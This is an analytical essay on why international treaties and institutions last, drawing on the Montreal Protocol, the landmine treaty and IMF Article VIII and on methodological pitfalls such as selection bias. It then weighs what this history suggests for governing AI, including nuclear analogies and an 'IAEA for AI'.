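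Chemical weapons are easier to inspect. An army needs them by the tonne, and destroying them safely takes years, so inspectors can watch. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention, verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. The convention also bans trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join.

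Inspection didn't guarantee compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The convention's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018, and the other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because they feared the embarrassment of being wrong or the need to respond if they were right.

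No state has withdrawn from the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Biological Weapons Convention. Both have lasted despite serious violations, and the biological convention has no inspectors, so a treaty can survive without inspections or full compliance. The two conventions differ in effectiveness, however. Inspectors confirmed that governments had destroyed their declared chemical weapons and identified who was responsible for several chemical attacks, whereas outsiders needed a defector to learn how large the Soviet biological programme was. Because the two kinds of weapon differ so much, a biological inspectorate modelled on the chemical one might still not have uncovered the Soviet Biopreparat programme.

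### How the Montreal Protocol works

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Governments signed it in September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Every UN member state has since joined. Members have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals the protocol controls, and a 2022 scientific assessment for the UN projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

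Trade restrictions were one of three features that made the Montreal Protocol attractive to join and stay in. The first members agreed to stop trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this made joining more attractive as membership grew. Suppose that switching to substitutes costs a country 4, and that it loses 0.05 in trade for every member that closes its market. Staying out costs the country 2 when the treaty has 40 members, so it does better outside, but 6 when there are 120, so it does better inside. Above 80 members, the collaboration problem becomes closer to a coordination problem.

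Poorer countries also needed money. They got ten extra years to meet the limits, but the governments of China and India, which expected to need millions of refrigerators, still refused to join. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay the added cost of switching, with $160 million for the first three years, or $240 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The members can also tighten the limits without a new treaty. The 1987 text only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. A two-thirds majority can adjust the limits on chemicals already on the list, and the change binds every member, including those that voted against it. In practice the members have decided by consensus. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment,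 which each government has to ratify.

Atmospheric measurements provide some verification. In 2018 scientists reported that annual emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan showed that roughly half of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Scientists discovered the problem without inspecting factories, although detection took several years.

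### Good design or an easier problem?

The ozone problem was unusually favourable to cooperation. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Acting alone would still have brought $1.4 trillion in benefits. These figures depend on how one values lives far in the future, but the gap is so large that the benefits exceed the costs under almost any assumption. The United States gained by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

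The industry was also small, with fewer than twenty companies making most of the world's CFCs and DuPont alone making about a quarter. DuPont could hope to sell the substitutes, and American producers preferred a worldwide limit to one that applied only to them. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many of the early cuts were no larger than countries would have made for their own benefit.

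However, the treaty helped produce good substitutes. Chemists knew of promising compounds in the 1970s, but DuPont cut back its research around 1980 because nobody would buy a more expensive product while CFCs were legal. Research increased again once limits looked likely. Electronics companies, which had called CFC solvents indispensable, found that they could clean many circuit boards with water or skip cleaning them.

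Methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages ozone, helps separate the two explanations because the same treaty controls it with the same trade rules and voting procedure, but strawberry and tomato growers had no equally good replacement. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, except for a few essential purposes, but that year the United States obtained permission to use more than a third of the amount it had formerly used. Ending most of this use took more than another decade. The treaty's design kept its members in and eventually produced the cuts, but much more slowly where substitutes were poor.

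Design therefore mattered most for countries with less to gain than the United States. Rich countries had good reasons of their own to start cutting. The fund and the trade limits gave China, India and many smaller economies a reason to follow. (Strong designs may also be easier to agree on when a problem is easy, which makes the two explanations hard to separate completely.)

### Leaving the landmine treaty

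The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Treaty, relied more heavily on a shared norm. It forbids members to make, store or use anti-personnel mines, which go off when somebody steps on them, and offers no trade advantage for joining. Campaigners and middle-sized powers such as Canada led the negotiations outside the usual UN disarmament talks, where any government could block a decision. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the norm had some influence on non-members. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that since the treaty began, the United States has used such mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002.

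Then five members that border Russia moved to leave the landmine ban treaty. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawal in March 2025, citing growing military threats from Russia and Belarus (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). According to the mine-clearance charity MAG, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be bound on 27 December 2025, with Finland due to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. They were the first withdrawals from the treaty to take effect.

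The norm against landmines had always depended on how Russia's neighbours judged the risk of war. Finland, which shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, joined the Mine Ban Treaty only in 2012, and Poland ratified it in the same year. Membership was a small military disadvantage while an invasion seemed unlikely. That disadvantage grew after Russia attacked Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines on a huge scale, because the treaty stopped Russia's neighbours from using a weapon that Russia had never given up.

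All five countries are still members of the NPT. As NATO members, they can rely on the alliance's nuclear weapons instead of building their own, which fits the view that security guarantees help limit proliferation. NATO also promises to defend them against an invasion, but their governments evidently don't want to depend on that promise alone to hold the border in the first days of a war.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. The treaty requires six months' notice, and if the departing country is at war when that period ends, it stays bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted to stop governments from leaving when they would most want to use mines. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". The exit rule has kept Ukraine in the treaty, but ABC News' *Global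 land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that researchers found Ukraine using mines.

Most of this damage does not show up in the number of members. The treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals, and MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) puts the current number at 162, including Lebanon, a new member. That is a fall of only about 2 percent, but the countries that left are among those most likely to need mines, and a ban works by restraining members that want the weapon. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines again.

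## Does survival show that a design works?

The Montreal Protocol has trade restrictions, a fund for poorer members and a simple way to tighten its limits, and it has lasted for almost forty years. Someone drafting an AI treaty might want to copy all three features. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. The regime lasted.
2. It had a certain feature.
3. The feature helped it last.
4. A new regime with the same feature will also last.

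Historians can usually establish the first two steps. The third is a claim about causes, and the fourth assumes that the same cause will work in new conditions. The same argument can be made from failure, for example that a new treaty should have no fixed expiry date because New START had one and ended.

### The cases that drop out of sight

People who look for lessons in long-lived regimes often study only those regimes, so they can't tell whether a common feature made survival more likely. Suppose that 60 out of 100 regimes survive, and that 54 of the 60 have a permanent secretariat. If 36 of the 40 regimes that ended had one too, the share is 90 percent in both groups, and regimes survived 60 percent of the time with or without a secretariat.

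The ABM Treaty had a withdrawal clause and lasted almost thirty years, but many shorter-lived agreements had one too. Debre and Dijkstra found that these clauses had no measurable effect on the survival of organizations.

The political scientist Barbara Geddes described the wider problem in a 1990 article, *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, noticed that their governments repressed trade unions, and inferred that repression helped growth. When Geddes looked at developing countries in general, including those that repressed unions and stayed poor, the relationship almost vanished.

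Studying only failures causes the same problem. Nearly every treaty that collapsed did so after its members had quarrelled, but the members of most treaties still in force have quarrelled too. A list of collapses can't show how often a quarrel leads to collapse.

Some designs are never tried, so they have no record of survival or failure. The body proposed in the Baruch Plan would have been far more powerful than the IAEA, but governments never set it up, so no dataset of international organizations includes it. If governments adopt demanding designs only where agreement is fairly easy, those designs will look more durable than they would if governments tried them everywhere.

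### One long life, several explanations

A regime has many features, and any of them might explain its survival. The Montreal Protocol had its three design features, but it also addressed an unusually easy problem. Even those three features, each present or absent, allow eight combinations, and governments have tried only one of them on the ozone layer.

Failures can have too many causes as well. Dropping the veto clause from the Baruch Plan, for example, would probably not have saved it.

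Regimes also last for different reasons, and some of those reasons don't show that the design works. The Universal Postal Union lasts because every country gains from delivering the others' mail. A zombie organization may last because nobody bothers to close it. The Biological Weapons Convention survived a huge Soviet violation partly because it had no inspectors to expose it. A rule that lets any member block a decision might keep every government in an organization for a century while preventing it from doing anything. Anyone who copies the features of long-lived regimes could therefore copy the ones that made them ineffective.

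### When governments fit the design to the problem

Even a complete list of past and present regimes would leave the hardest difficulty. Governments choose a design with the problem in mind, not at random, and the problem also affects how long the regime lasts.

Suppose governments create 100 regimes for easy problems and 100 for hard ones. They give a strong design, with inspectors and penalties, to 80 of the regimes for easy problems but only 20 of those for hard problems, because rivals facing a hard problem can rarely agree on inspectors. Whatever their design, 80 percent of the regimes for easy problems survive, compared with 40 percent of those for hard problems.

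| | Strong design | Weak design |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 64 of 80 survive | 16 of 20 survive |
| Hard problems | 8 of 20 survive | 32 of 80 survive |
| All regimes | 72 of 100 survive | 48 of 100 survive |

Strong designs survive 72 percent of the time and weak ones 48 percent, even though design has no effect on survival. The 24-point difference arises entirely because most of the strong designs were applied to easy problems.

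Governments could also do the opposite and save their inspectors for the hard cases. Suppose they give strong designs to 20 of the easy problems and 80 of the hard ones, and that a strong design now raises survival by ten percentage points for either kind of problem. Strong designs then survive 58 percent of the time and weak ones 72 percent, so strong designs look harmful even though they help every regime that has them.

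Comparing strong and weak designs separately for easy and hard problems fully removes the false effect only if researchers classify the problems correctly. In the table, where difficulty is known, the survival rates within each row are equal, so the comparison gives the right answer. With real problems, researchers have to judge difficulty themselves. If they misjudge one problem in five, strong designs in the first example still appear to do almost 18 points better within each group, so the comparison removes only about a quarter of the false effect.

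Governments also choose how many staff an organization gets, which makes the long lives of organizations with large secretariats hard to interpret.

### Is high compliance good news?

Researchers who study whether states keep their treaties face the same difficulty and have worked on it longer. In the early 1990s Abram Chayes, Antonia Handler Chayes, Oran Young and others observed that states comply with most of their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They blamed most violations on vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, and unexpected social or economic changes. They advised helping violators instead of threatening them.

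Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but did not accept that punishment was unnecessary. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than they used to, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

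States can choose treaties that are easy to comply with. Downs and colleagues define the "depth" of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because a government gains almost nothing by breaking it.

In one example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent if they had no agreement. As a treaty cuts tariffs further, both countries benefit more from keeping it, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. If each country values the next period at 95 percent of the present one, the threat of two periods of retaliation can protect a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

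Several well-known arms treaties look shallow by this measure. SALT II, a 1979 US-Soviet agreement, would have let the number of long-range land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40 percent by 1985. Counting the cruise missiles it allowed on bombers, total nuclear weapons could have grown by 50 to 70 percent. By contrast, Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty as the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. The United States also exceeded the limits, with two converted aircraft carriers that weighed close to 36,000 tons when the treaty allowed 33,000.

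Trade rules became more demanding and better enforced at the same time. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it, and members authorized sanctions only once. In the agreements that created the World Trade Organization in 1995, governments cut trade barriers much further and made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

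The weak point in this argument is that nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, and Downs and colleagues admit that their measure of depth is crude. The INF and START treaties required large arms cuts without any formal means of punishment. Downs and colleagues partly discount these cases because the Soviet political system was collapsing, which is reasonable but removes some of the best evidence against their argument. In the trade example, depth and enforcement rose together, but this doesn't prove that the deeper cuts depended on enforcement.

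Their warning still applies to durability. A shallow treaty can last for decades with excellent compliance and no penalties because its members have little reason to leave. Its record is weak evidence that a more demanding treaty could do without penalties.

### Do treaties constrain or screen?

A treaty constrains governments if joining changes how they behave, and screens them if it mainly attracts governments that would have behaved the same way without it. Political scientists have argued over this difference in most detail when studying Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement.

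By accepting Article VIII, a government promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest on foreign loans. If a local company owes money to a foreign supplier, it must be able to get the foreign currency to pay. IMF members can put off accepting this obligation for as long as they like, but once they accept it they can't withdraw. The IMF gives no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes violations, so Article VIII is a fairly clean test of whether a legal promise matters in itself.

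Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, analyzed about 3,100 yearly observations of 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, controlling for economic growth, trade shocks, the balance of payments, currency reserves and borrowing from the IMF. In a given year, a country that had not accepted Article VIII had an 87 percent chance of restricting payments, compared with 69 percent for a country that had accepted it and was in the same economic position. The gap peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country last had restrictions, and had practically disappeared after six years.

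Simmons thought that governments kept the promise because they wanted to protect their reputation with investors, who could take their business elsewhere. According to a footnote in the article, the model doesn't account for how countries came to accept Article VIII, except by including economic conditions that might influence the decision.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, went back to the same data and looked at what countries did before they signed. Around four years before signing, the share with restrictions fell sharply, from 70 to 31 percent. After allowing for economic conditions, countries that were about to sign behaved just like those that already had. The Fund's own practice helps explain this, since it usually encouraged governments to lift their restrictions first and sign afterwards.

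Some reasons for signing are hard to measure, such as a government's determination to open its economy. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: one for whether a country signs, one for whether signatories restrict payments, and one for whether non-signatories do. If an unmeasured factor makes countries both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments, the parts of signing and restriction that the equations don't explain will be negatively correlated. Among signatories, the correlation was −0.53.

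According to this model, selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the effect that the standard method attributed to the treaty. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them and by almost nothing after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen. Qualifying for it takes enough political effort to deter governments that don't intend to comply, so investors can learn something from a signature even if signing doesn't change how a government behaves.

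Simmons and Hopkins (2005) made three replies in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. The first was that the two explanations are compatible. A serious promise ought to attract governments that expect to keep it, and those governments may later face temptations they hadn't foreseen. Some may also have lifted their restrictions early because they planned to sign, in which case the treaty caused part of the improvement that came before signing.

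Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault in von Stein's model. It included a variable marking the years after a country had signed, which perfectly predicts whether the country has signed, and the method can't produce valid estimates in that case. Von Stein had also changed several things at once, including how the model handled time. When Simmons and Hopkins kept the other changes but removed the correction for selection, the estimated effect rose from 9.8 to 13.7 points for countries in their first year since a restriction, and from 12.9 to 16.4 points for those in their second. Selection therefore explained about four points, much less than von Stein's results had suggested.

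Finally, they tried a different method, called matching. They followed each of 66 signatories for six years and searched 1,634 other six-year periods for nearly identical countries that had not signed. Each match needed the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. They also used signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. Between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories had a suitable match. Signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to have restrictions in the year after signing, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1 points.

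Matching can only balance what researchers have measured, as Simmons and Hopkins accept. A particular worry is when countries lifted their restrictions. In one of their matched samples, 66 percent of the countries that signed still had restrictions the year before. The Fund generally didn't let a country sign while it was restricting payments, so a new finance minister might have lifted the restrictions and signed in the same year. Matching on the four previous years would miss that decision.

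Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, returned to the dispute with a model that, like von Stein's, allows for hidden causes but makes fewer assumptions about their statistical form. They estimated that Article VIII reduced the chance of restrictions by 5.9 percentage points among countries that signed, and would have reduced it by 10.5 points among those that didn't. They read the difference as evidence of screening, because the countries that stayed out would have had to change more. But they also found a constraining effect, which stayed between 5 and 10 points for about a decade.

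| Study | How it handles the choice to sign | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Controls for economic conditions | 18 points overall, 27 at the peak |
| von Stein | Models hidden causes | 13 points at first, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matches similar countries | 24 points in the year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Models hidden causes more flexibly | 6 points for signatories, lasting about a decade |

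All four studies find some effect, so Article VIII probably did constrain governments a little. The best guess is towards the lower end of the range, because the two highest estimates don't allow for hidden causes. Braumoeller and colleagues also tested matching on simulated data with a hidden cause, and its estimates missed the true effect by 40 to 145 percent.

Screening gives little protection if the government that passed the screen loses office. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren later found, also by matching, that compliance with Article VIII depended partly on whether a country's leadership had since moved to the left or the right. The naval treaties had the same weakness because they relied on a few Japanese leaders whose opponents eventually took control.

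The Article VIII data are also unusually good, covering more than a hundred countries over three decades with a clear record each year of who complied. Even so, the estimates differ by a factor of about four. No comparable data exist for arms control agreements between great powers, so claims about the effect of a particular design feature in one of those agreements deserve much wider margins of error.

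### Explaining old designs and making new ones

*Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001) summarizes a project that treats international institutions as deliberate attempts to solve particular problems. The project describes institutions by their membership, the range of issues they cover, how centralized they are, who controls them and how flexible they are. Its organizers proposed sixteen conjectures about when states choose each feature, and eight case studies tested the conjectures that applied to their cases.

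Nearly 70 percent of the results strongly supported the conjectures, and about 11 percent strongly contradicted them. For example, all five studies that looked at flexibility and uncertainty found that states chose more flexible rules when they were less sure about future conditions. But the organizers had expected states to restrict membership when cheating was a serious danger, and all three studies that examined this found otherwise. Excluding likely offenders can defeat the purpose of an agreement. If an upstream country pollutes a river, the countries downstream need it in the agreement.

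If the project is right that states choose designs to suit their problems, simple comparisons of survival rates are unreliable, as the 200 imaginary regimes illustrate. The more skillfully states choose designs, the more a design's survival record reflects the problems they chose it for.

Alexander Wendt, whom the organizers invited to respond, raised a different objection in *Driving with the Rearview Mirror*. He argued that explaining institutions is about the past, whereas making them is about the future. A government designing a new institution needs to know which designs are effective and which values the institution should serve, and it can't learn either from an account of why earlier governments chose their designs.

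Koremenos and colleagues replied to part of this. Wendt wanted them to test their theory against rivals, such as theories that stress norms and identity. They thought such tests exaggerate the differences between theories that may each explain part of the same case, and that they could check their conjectures directly against the evidence. They also see rational design as forward-looking, with states choosing rules for problems they expect to face.

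That is a fair description of the states, but it doesn't fully answer Wendt. Suppose a study finds that doctors give a certain drug mostly to their sickest patients. The finding explains the doctors' choices, and if the doctors are experienced, those choices are some evidence that the drug helps, though much weaker evidence than a record of which patients recovered. Similarly, the project shows that governments often choose flexible rules when they are uncertain, but not that flexible rules then work better.

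Other critics questioned the evidence. *The Limits of ‘Rational Design’* (Duffield, 2003) found shortcomings both in the project's framework and in how its contributors tested it. *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time* (Koremenos and Snidal, 2003) replied that case studies provide stronger evidence when a common theory connects them. A common theory makes cases easier to compare, but it can't correct for contributors choosing cases that fit it. Koremenos and colleagues had acknowledged that the results could exaggerate how reliably a given problem leads to a given design, because contributors examined only the conjectures relevant to their cases.

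### When five collapses count as one

Writers on AI governance often support a claim with a list of cases. How much a longer list strengthens the claim depends on whether the cases are independent.

Suppose a researcher thinks cooperation between rivals is equally likely to be fragile or robust. Suppose also that any particular agreement is 1.5 times as likely to collapse if cooperation is fragile. One collapse then multiplies the odds of fragility by 1.5, which raises its probability from 50 to 60 percent. Five independent collapses multiply the odds by about 7.6 (1.5⁵), which raises the probability to 88 percent.

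Now suppose that a single war destroyed all five agreements, and that the first collapse made the other four certain. Those four would have happened whether cooperation was fragile or robust, so they add no information. The odds stay near 1.5 and the probability near 60 percent. Most real cases fall in between. If each collapse after the first multiplies the odds by 1.1, all five together give odds of about 2.2, or a probability of 69 percent.

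Many cases in the history of international institutions are related to one another. The Warsaw Pact and Comecon both ended because Soviet power ended. The ABM, INF and New START treaties had the same two parties, and the last two ended during the same decline in relations. Five countries left the landmine treaty within two months of each other, all because of their neighbour Russia.

Surviving institutions can also be related to one another. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank were both created at the same conference in 1944 and have had the same leading member ever since. Neighbouring governments also influence one another. Simmons found that when the share of countries in a region that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF's treaty rose by ten percentage points, the others became about 31 percent more likely to accept it in a given year. Ten acceptances from one region are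 therefore weaker evidence of the article's appeal than ten from around the world.

### Evidence that does help

The simplest improvement on asking only what survivors had in common is to compare them with failures that faced similar pressure, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni did for the organizations that went through the First World War. Such a comparison still can't fully separate the effects of an organization's design from those of its task.

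Historians can also test an explanation within a single case by checking whether the steps it implies took place, a method called process tracing. If the Montreal Protocol's fund persuaded China and India to join, their governments should have asked for money beforehand and joined soon after getting it. Both things happened. The evidence would be weaker if records of their internal discussions showed that they had already decided to join for other reasons.

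One good document can be stronger evidence than a long list of cases. Suppose historians would have a 40 percent chance of finding a memo that recommends membership because of the fund if the fund was decisive, and a 5 percent chance if it wasn't. Finding the memo would multiply the odds that the fund was decisive by eight, slightly more than the five independent collapses did in the earlier example. Not finding it would be much weaker evidence against the explanation, because historians would usually fail to find such a memo even if the explanation were right. Officials also write memos to justify decisions they have already made, and many relevant archives, especially in Moscow and Beijing, remain closed.

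A third kind of evidence comes from comparing pairs of nearly identical cases. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which Lipscy compared, make a better pair than the biological and chemical weapons conventions because they have more in common. Sometimes one treaty provides both cases, as the Washington Naval Treaty did by limiting the number of capital ships but not of cruisers. Simmons and Hopkins used matching to extend this idea to dozens of pairs. With either method, the two cases in a pair may differ in something nobody has measured.

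Researchers can also write down and date their predictions before they know the results, so that the predictions can turn out to be wrong. Almost any theory can explain a collapse that has already happened. Koremenos and colleagues partly did this by settling most of their conjectures before their contributors began the case studies, although the events in those studies had already happened.

The 66 organizations that the United States is leaving under its January 2026 memorandum would make a suitable test. Someone who thinks a large staff protects an organization could estimate the probability that each one will still hold regular meetings in 2031. One common scoring method squares the difference between the probability and the result, counting survival as 1 and an ending as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the organization survives and 0.64 if it ends,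 so the method penalizes overconfidence heavily. A second forecaster who ignored staff size could provide a baseline.

A single government's decision caused all 66 withdrawals, so they would provide little evidence about how often organizations survive an American exit in general. They would be more useful for comparing organizations with large and small staffs, because all of the organizations faced the same shock, as in the First World War. A good score still wouldn't prove that staff protects an organization, but it would show that the pattern holds in cases that weren't used to find it.

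## How far does the historical record carry over to AI?

The fund that helped bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol paid the extra cost of making refrigerators without CFCs. A fund for an AI treaty would have the same effect only if cost were keeping governments from joining. So even a correct explanation of why an old regime lasted doesn't tell us whether the same conditions hold for AI. Researchers have asked whether they do for trade, climate, nuclear weapons, encryption and genetic engineering, and they disagree about how much carries over.

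### One body or many?

Cihon and colleagues asked whether AI should have a single umbrella institution, as trade largely does, or many separate ones, as the environment does. They used the history of other regimes to assess six considerations.

| Consideration | Historical example | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | World Trade Organization (WTO) rules became so strong that drafters of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaching them | One body |
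| Cost of taking part | Hundreds of environmental agreements, each with its own meetings and reports, strain poorer countries | One body |
| Slowness and brittleness | The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and over seven more to enter into force | Many bodies |
| Wide membership or strict rules | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and it later left anyway | Many bodies |
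| Forum shopping | Rich countries moved intellectual property to the WTO, while campaigners left deadlocked UN talks and won a landmine ban elsewhere | Either |
| Coordination | Separate trade agreements grew together into the WTO, but this took decades | Either |

The Montreal Protocol is also an example of what can go wrong without a central authority. It encouraged companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, while countries were trying to slow climate change under other treaties. The protocol's members did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016.

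A central body has its own risks. Companies need to lobby only one institution, and its public failure could discredit later, better proposals. If it survives without achieving much, it may block them too. Cihon and colleagues call a badly designed central body "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend that governments not commit to one institution before watching whether the existing patchwork starts to organize itself. Their later article, *Fragmentation and the Future*, applies the same considerations to machines that could do most human work and reaches the same two conclusions.

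Each example illustrates a risk without showing how common it is, and some support arguments both for and against central power. The WTO is the best case for central power, but its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Reinsberg's finding that overlapping organizations tend to survive suggests that a patchwork of AI institutions could last a long time, but not that it would organize itself.

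### Encryption and genetic engineering as models

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compares AI with four technologies. Each suggests a different kind of governance, and which kind suits AI depends on how AI turns out.

| | Serious risks | Expensive to enter | Physical things to control | When its history would be the best guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
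| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI is dangerous and costly, and governments can track its hardware |
| Internet | No | Less and less | Yes | AI poses little danger |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes | AI is dangerous but cheap to develop |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No | As a warning against strict controls on software |

American officials tried for two decades to limit the spread of strong encryption. In 1979 the National Security Agency began talks with academics that led to an agreement on limited reviews of research. The government also treated encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Banks and online shops then came to depend on encryption, and the agreement broke down. A National Academies report in 1996 concluded that the benefits of wider use outweighed the drawbacks, and most of the export controls were gone within a few years. Determined foreign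 users had obtained strong encryption despite the controls. American software companies had lost sales, and the deliberately weak "export-grade" versions left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023.

In the 1970s, leading scientists asked for a worldwide pause on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and laboratories everywhere observed it. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which the work could resume. The research community was small, the question was mostly technical, and the researchers expected the pause to end. Calls for a pause on editing human embryos came later, when the field was larger and the disagreements were about ethics. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited in violation of Chinese rules. Vermeer thinks an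 AI moratorium would fail without agreement on the risks, and notes that many people who signed a call for one in 2023 ignored it themselves.

Vermeer's scheme is useful for working out what follows from a given view of AI, but the main disagreement is about which view is right. AI can also fit two of the rows at once. Training the largest models takes huge amounts of money and hardware, as enriching uranium does, but copying a finished model costs almost nothing, as with encryption software. The nuclear record may therefore be a better guide to rules on training, and the encryption record a better guide to rules on models already public.

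### What the nuclear analogy is good for

Proposals for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI borrow more from nuclear history than from anything else. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that used the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI. The 43 works in the review address four problems:

- **The early years of a new technology.** Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He infers that an AI developer can't count on secrecy to gain time for safety work.
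- **International security.** Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter a bid for dominance by threatening to disable the AI systems behind it.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Many authors consider the IAEA as a model.
- **Safety rules within a country.** Some would make AI developers prove in advance that risks stay below a set level, as operators of nuclear plants must.

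Hatz argues that many works comparing AI with nuclear weapons don't depend on a close likeness between the two, in reply to critics who often say they are too different to compare. Some of these works use concepts such as deterrence to describe how AI rivalry differs from the Cold War. Others draw warnings from failures. A few argue that equally radical ideas for AI deserve a hearing because leaders in the 1940s seriously discussed international ownership of atomic energy.

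The review can't measure how often the analogy misleads people, because Hatz left out works that discussed it without studying a nuclear case or theory in depth. The three uses also differ in strength. Anyone can check directly whether a concept such as deterrence fits the facts about AI. A warning depends on correctly explaining the past failure, and the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, each of which may have been enough. Leaders once discussed a radical plan, but that is weak evidence that their successors would adopt one or keep to it.

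The most ambitious use of the historical record is to copy a whole institution. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency to check that countries properly regulate their largest training runs. Under a separate agreement, only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

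According to Hatz, most scholars who consider an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, software is harder to track than uranium, and no event has alarmed governments about AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis (2026) argues that agreement requires a shared sense of threat, a common wish to act on it, and few participants. He thinks the Cuban missile crisis made Soviet and American leaders ready to negotiate, and he sees no such readiness over AI in Beijing or Moscow. *International AI Institutions*, which reviews 49 proposals for new bodies, adds that people who cite organizations founded decades ago often underestimate how much has changed. Governments now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies, and the United States increasingly prefers agreements that aren't legally binding.

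Lewis is right that fear can help, but governments founded the IAEA five years before the Cuban crisis, and fear didn't get the Baruch Plan adopted. The IAEA was easy for the superpowers to accept because it left their weapons and military secrets alone. An AI agency that inspected only countries without leading AI companies might have the same advantage. An agency that inspected the leading American and Chinese developers would not, so the IAEA's long life is poor evidence that such an agency would last.

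### Companies, copies and chips

Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes they later agreed to limit, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI. A government that accepts a limit on AI must therefore make its companies obey it, even when they have wealthy investors and close ties to their regulators. But companies can also help a regime last. DuPont preferred CFC rules that also bound its foreign rivals, and an AI company might prefer similar rules for AI.

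Software creates a problem that few older regimes had to face. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Soviet officials could repair a violation of the ABM Treaty by demolishing the radar at Krasnoyarsk. A company that published a forbidden model could delete its own copies, but nobody could prove that all the others were gone. Hatz cites Girish Sastry and colleagues, who note that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

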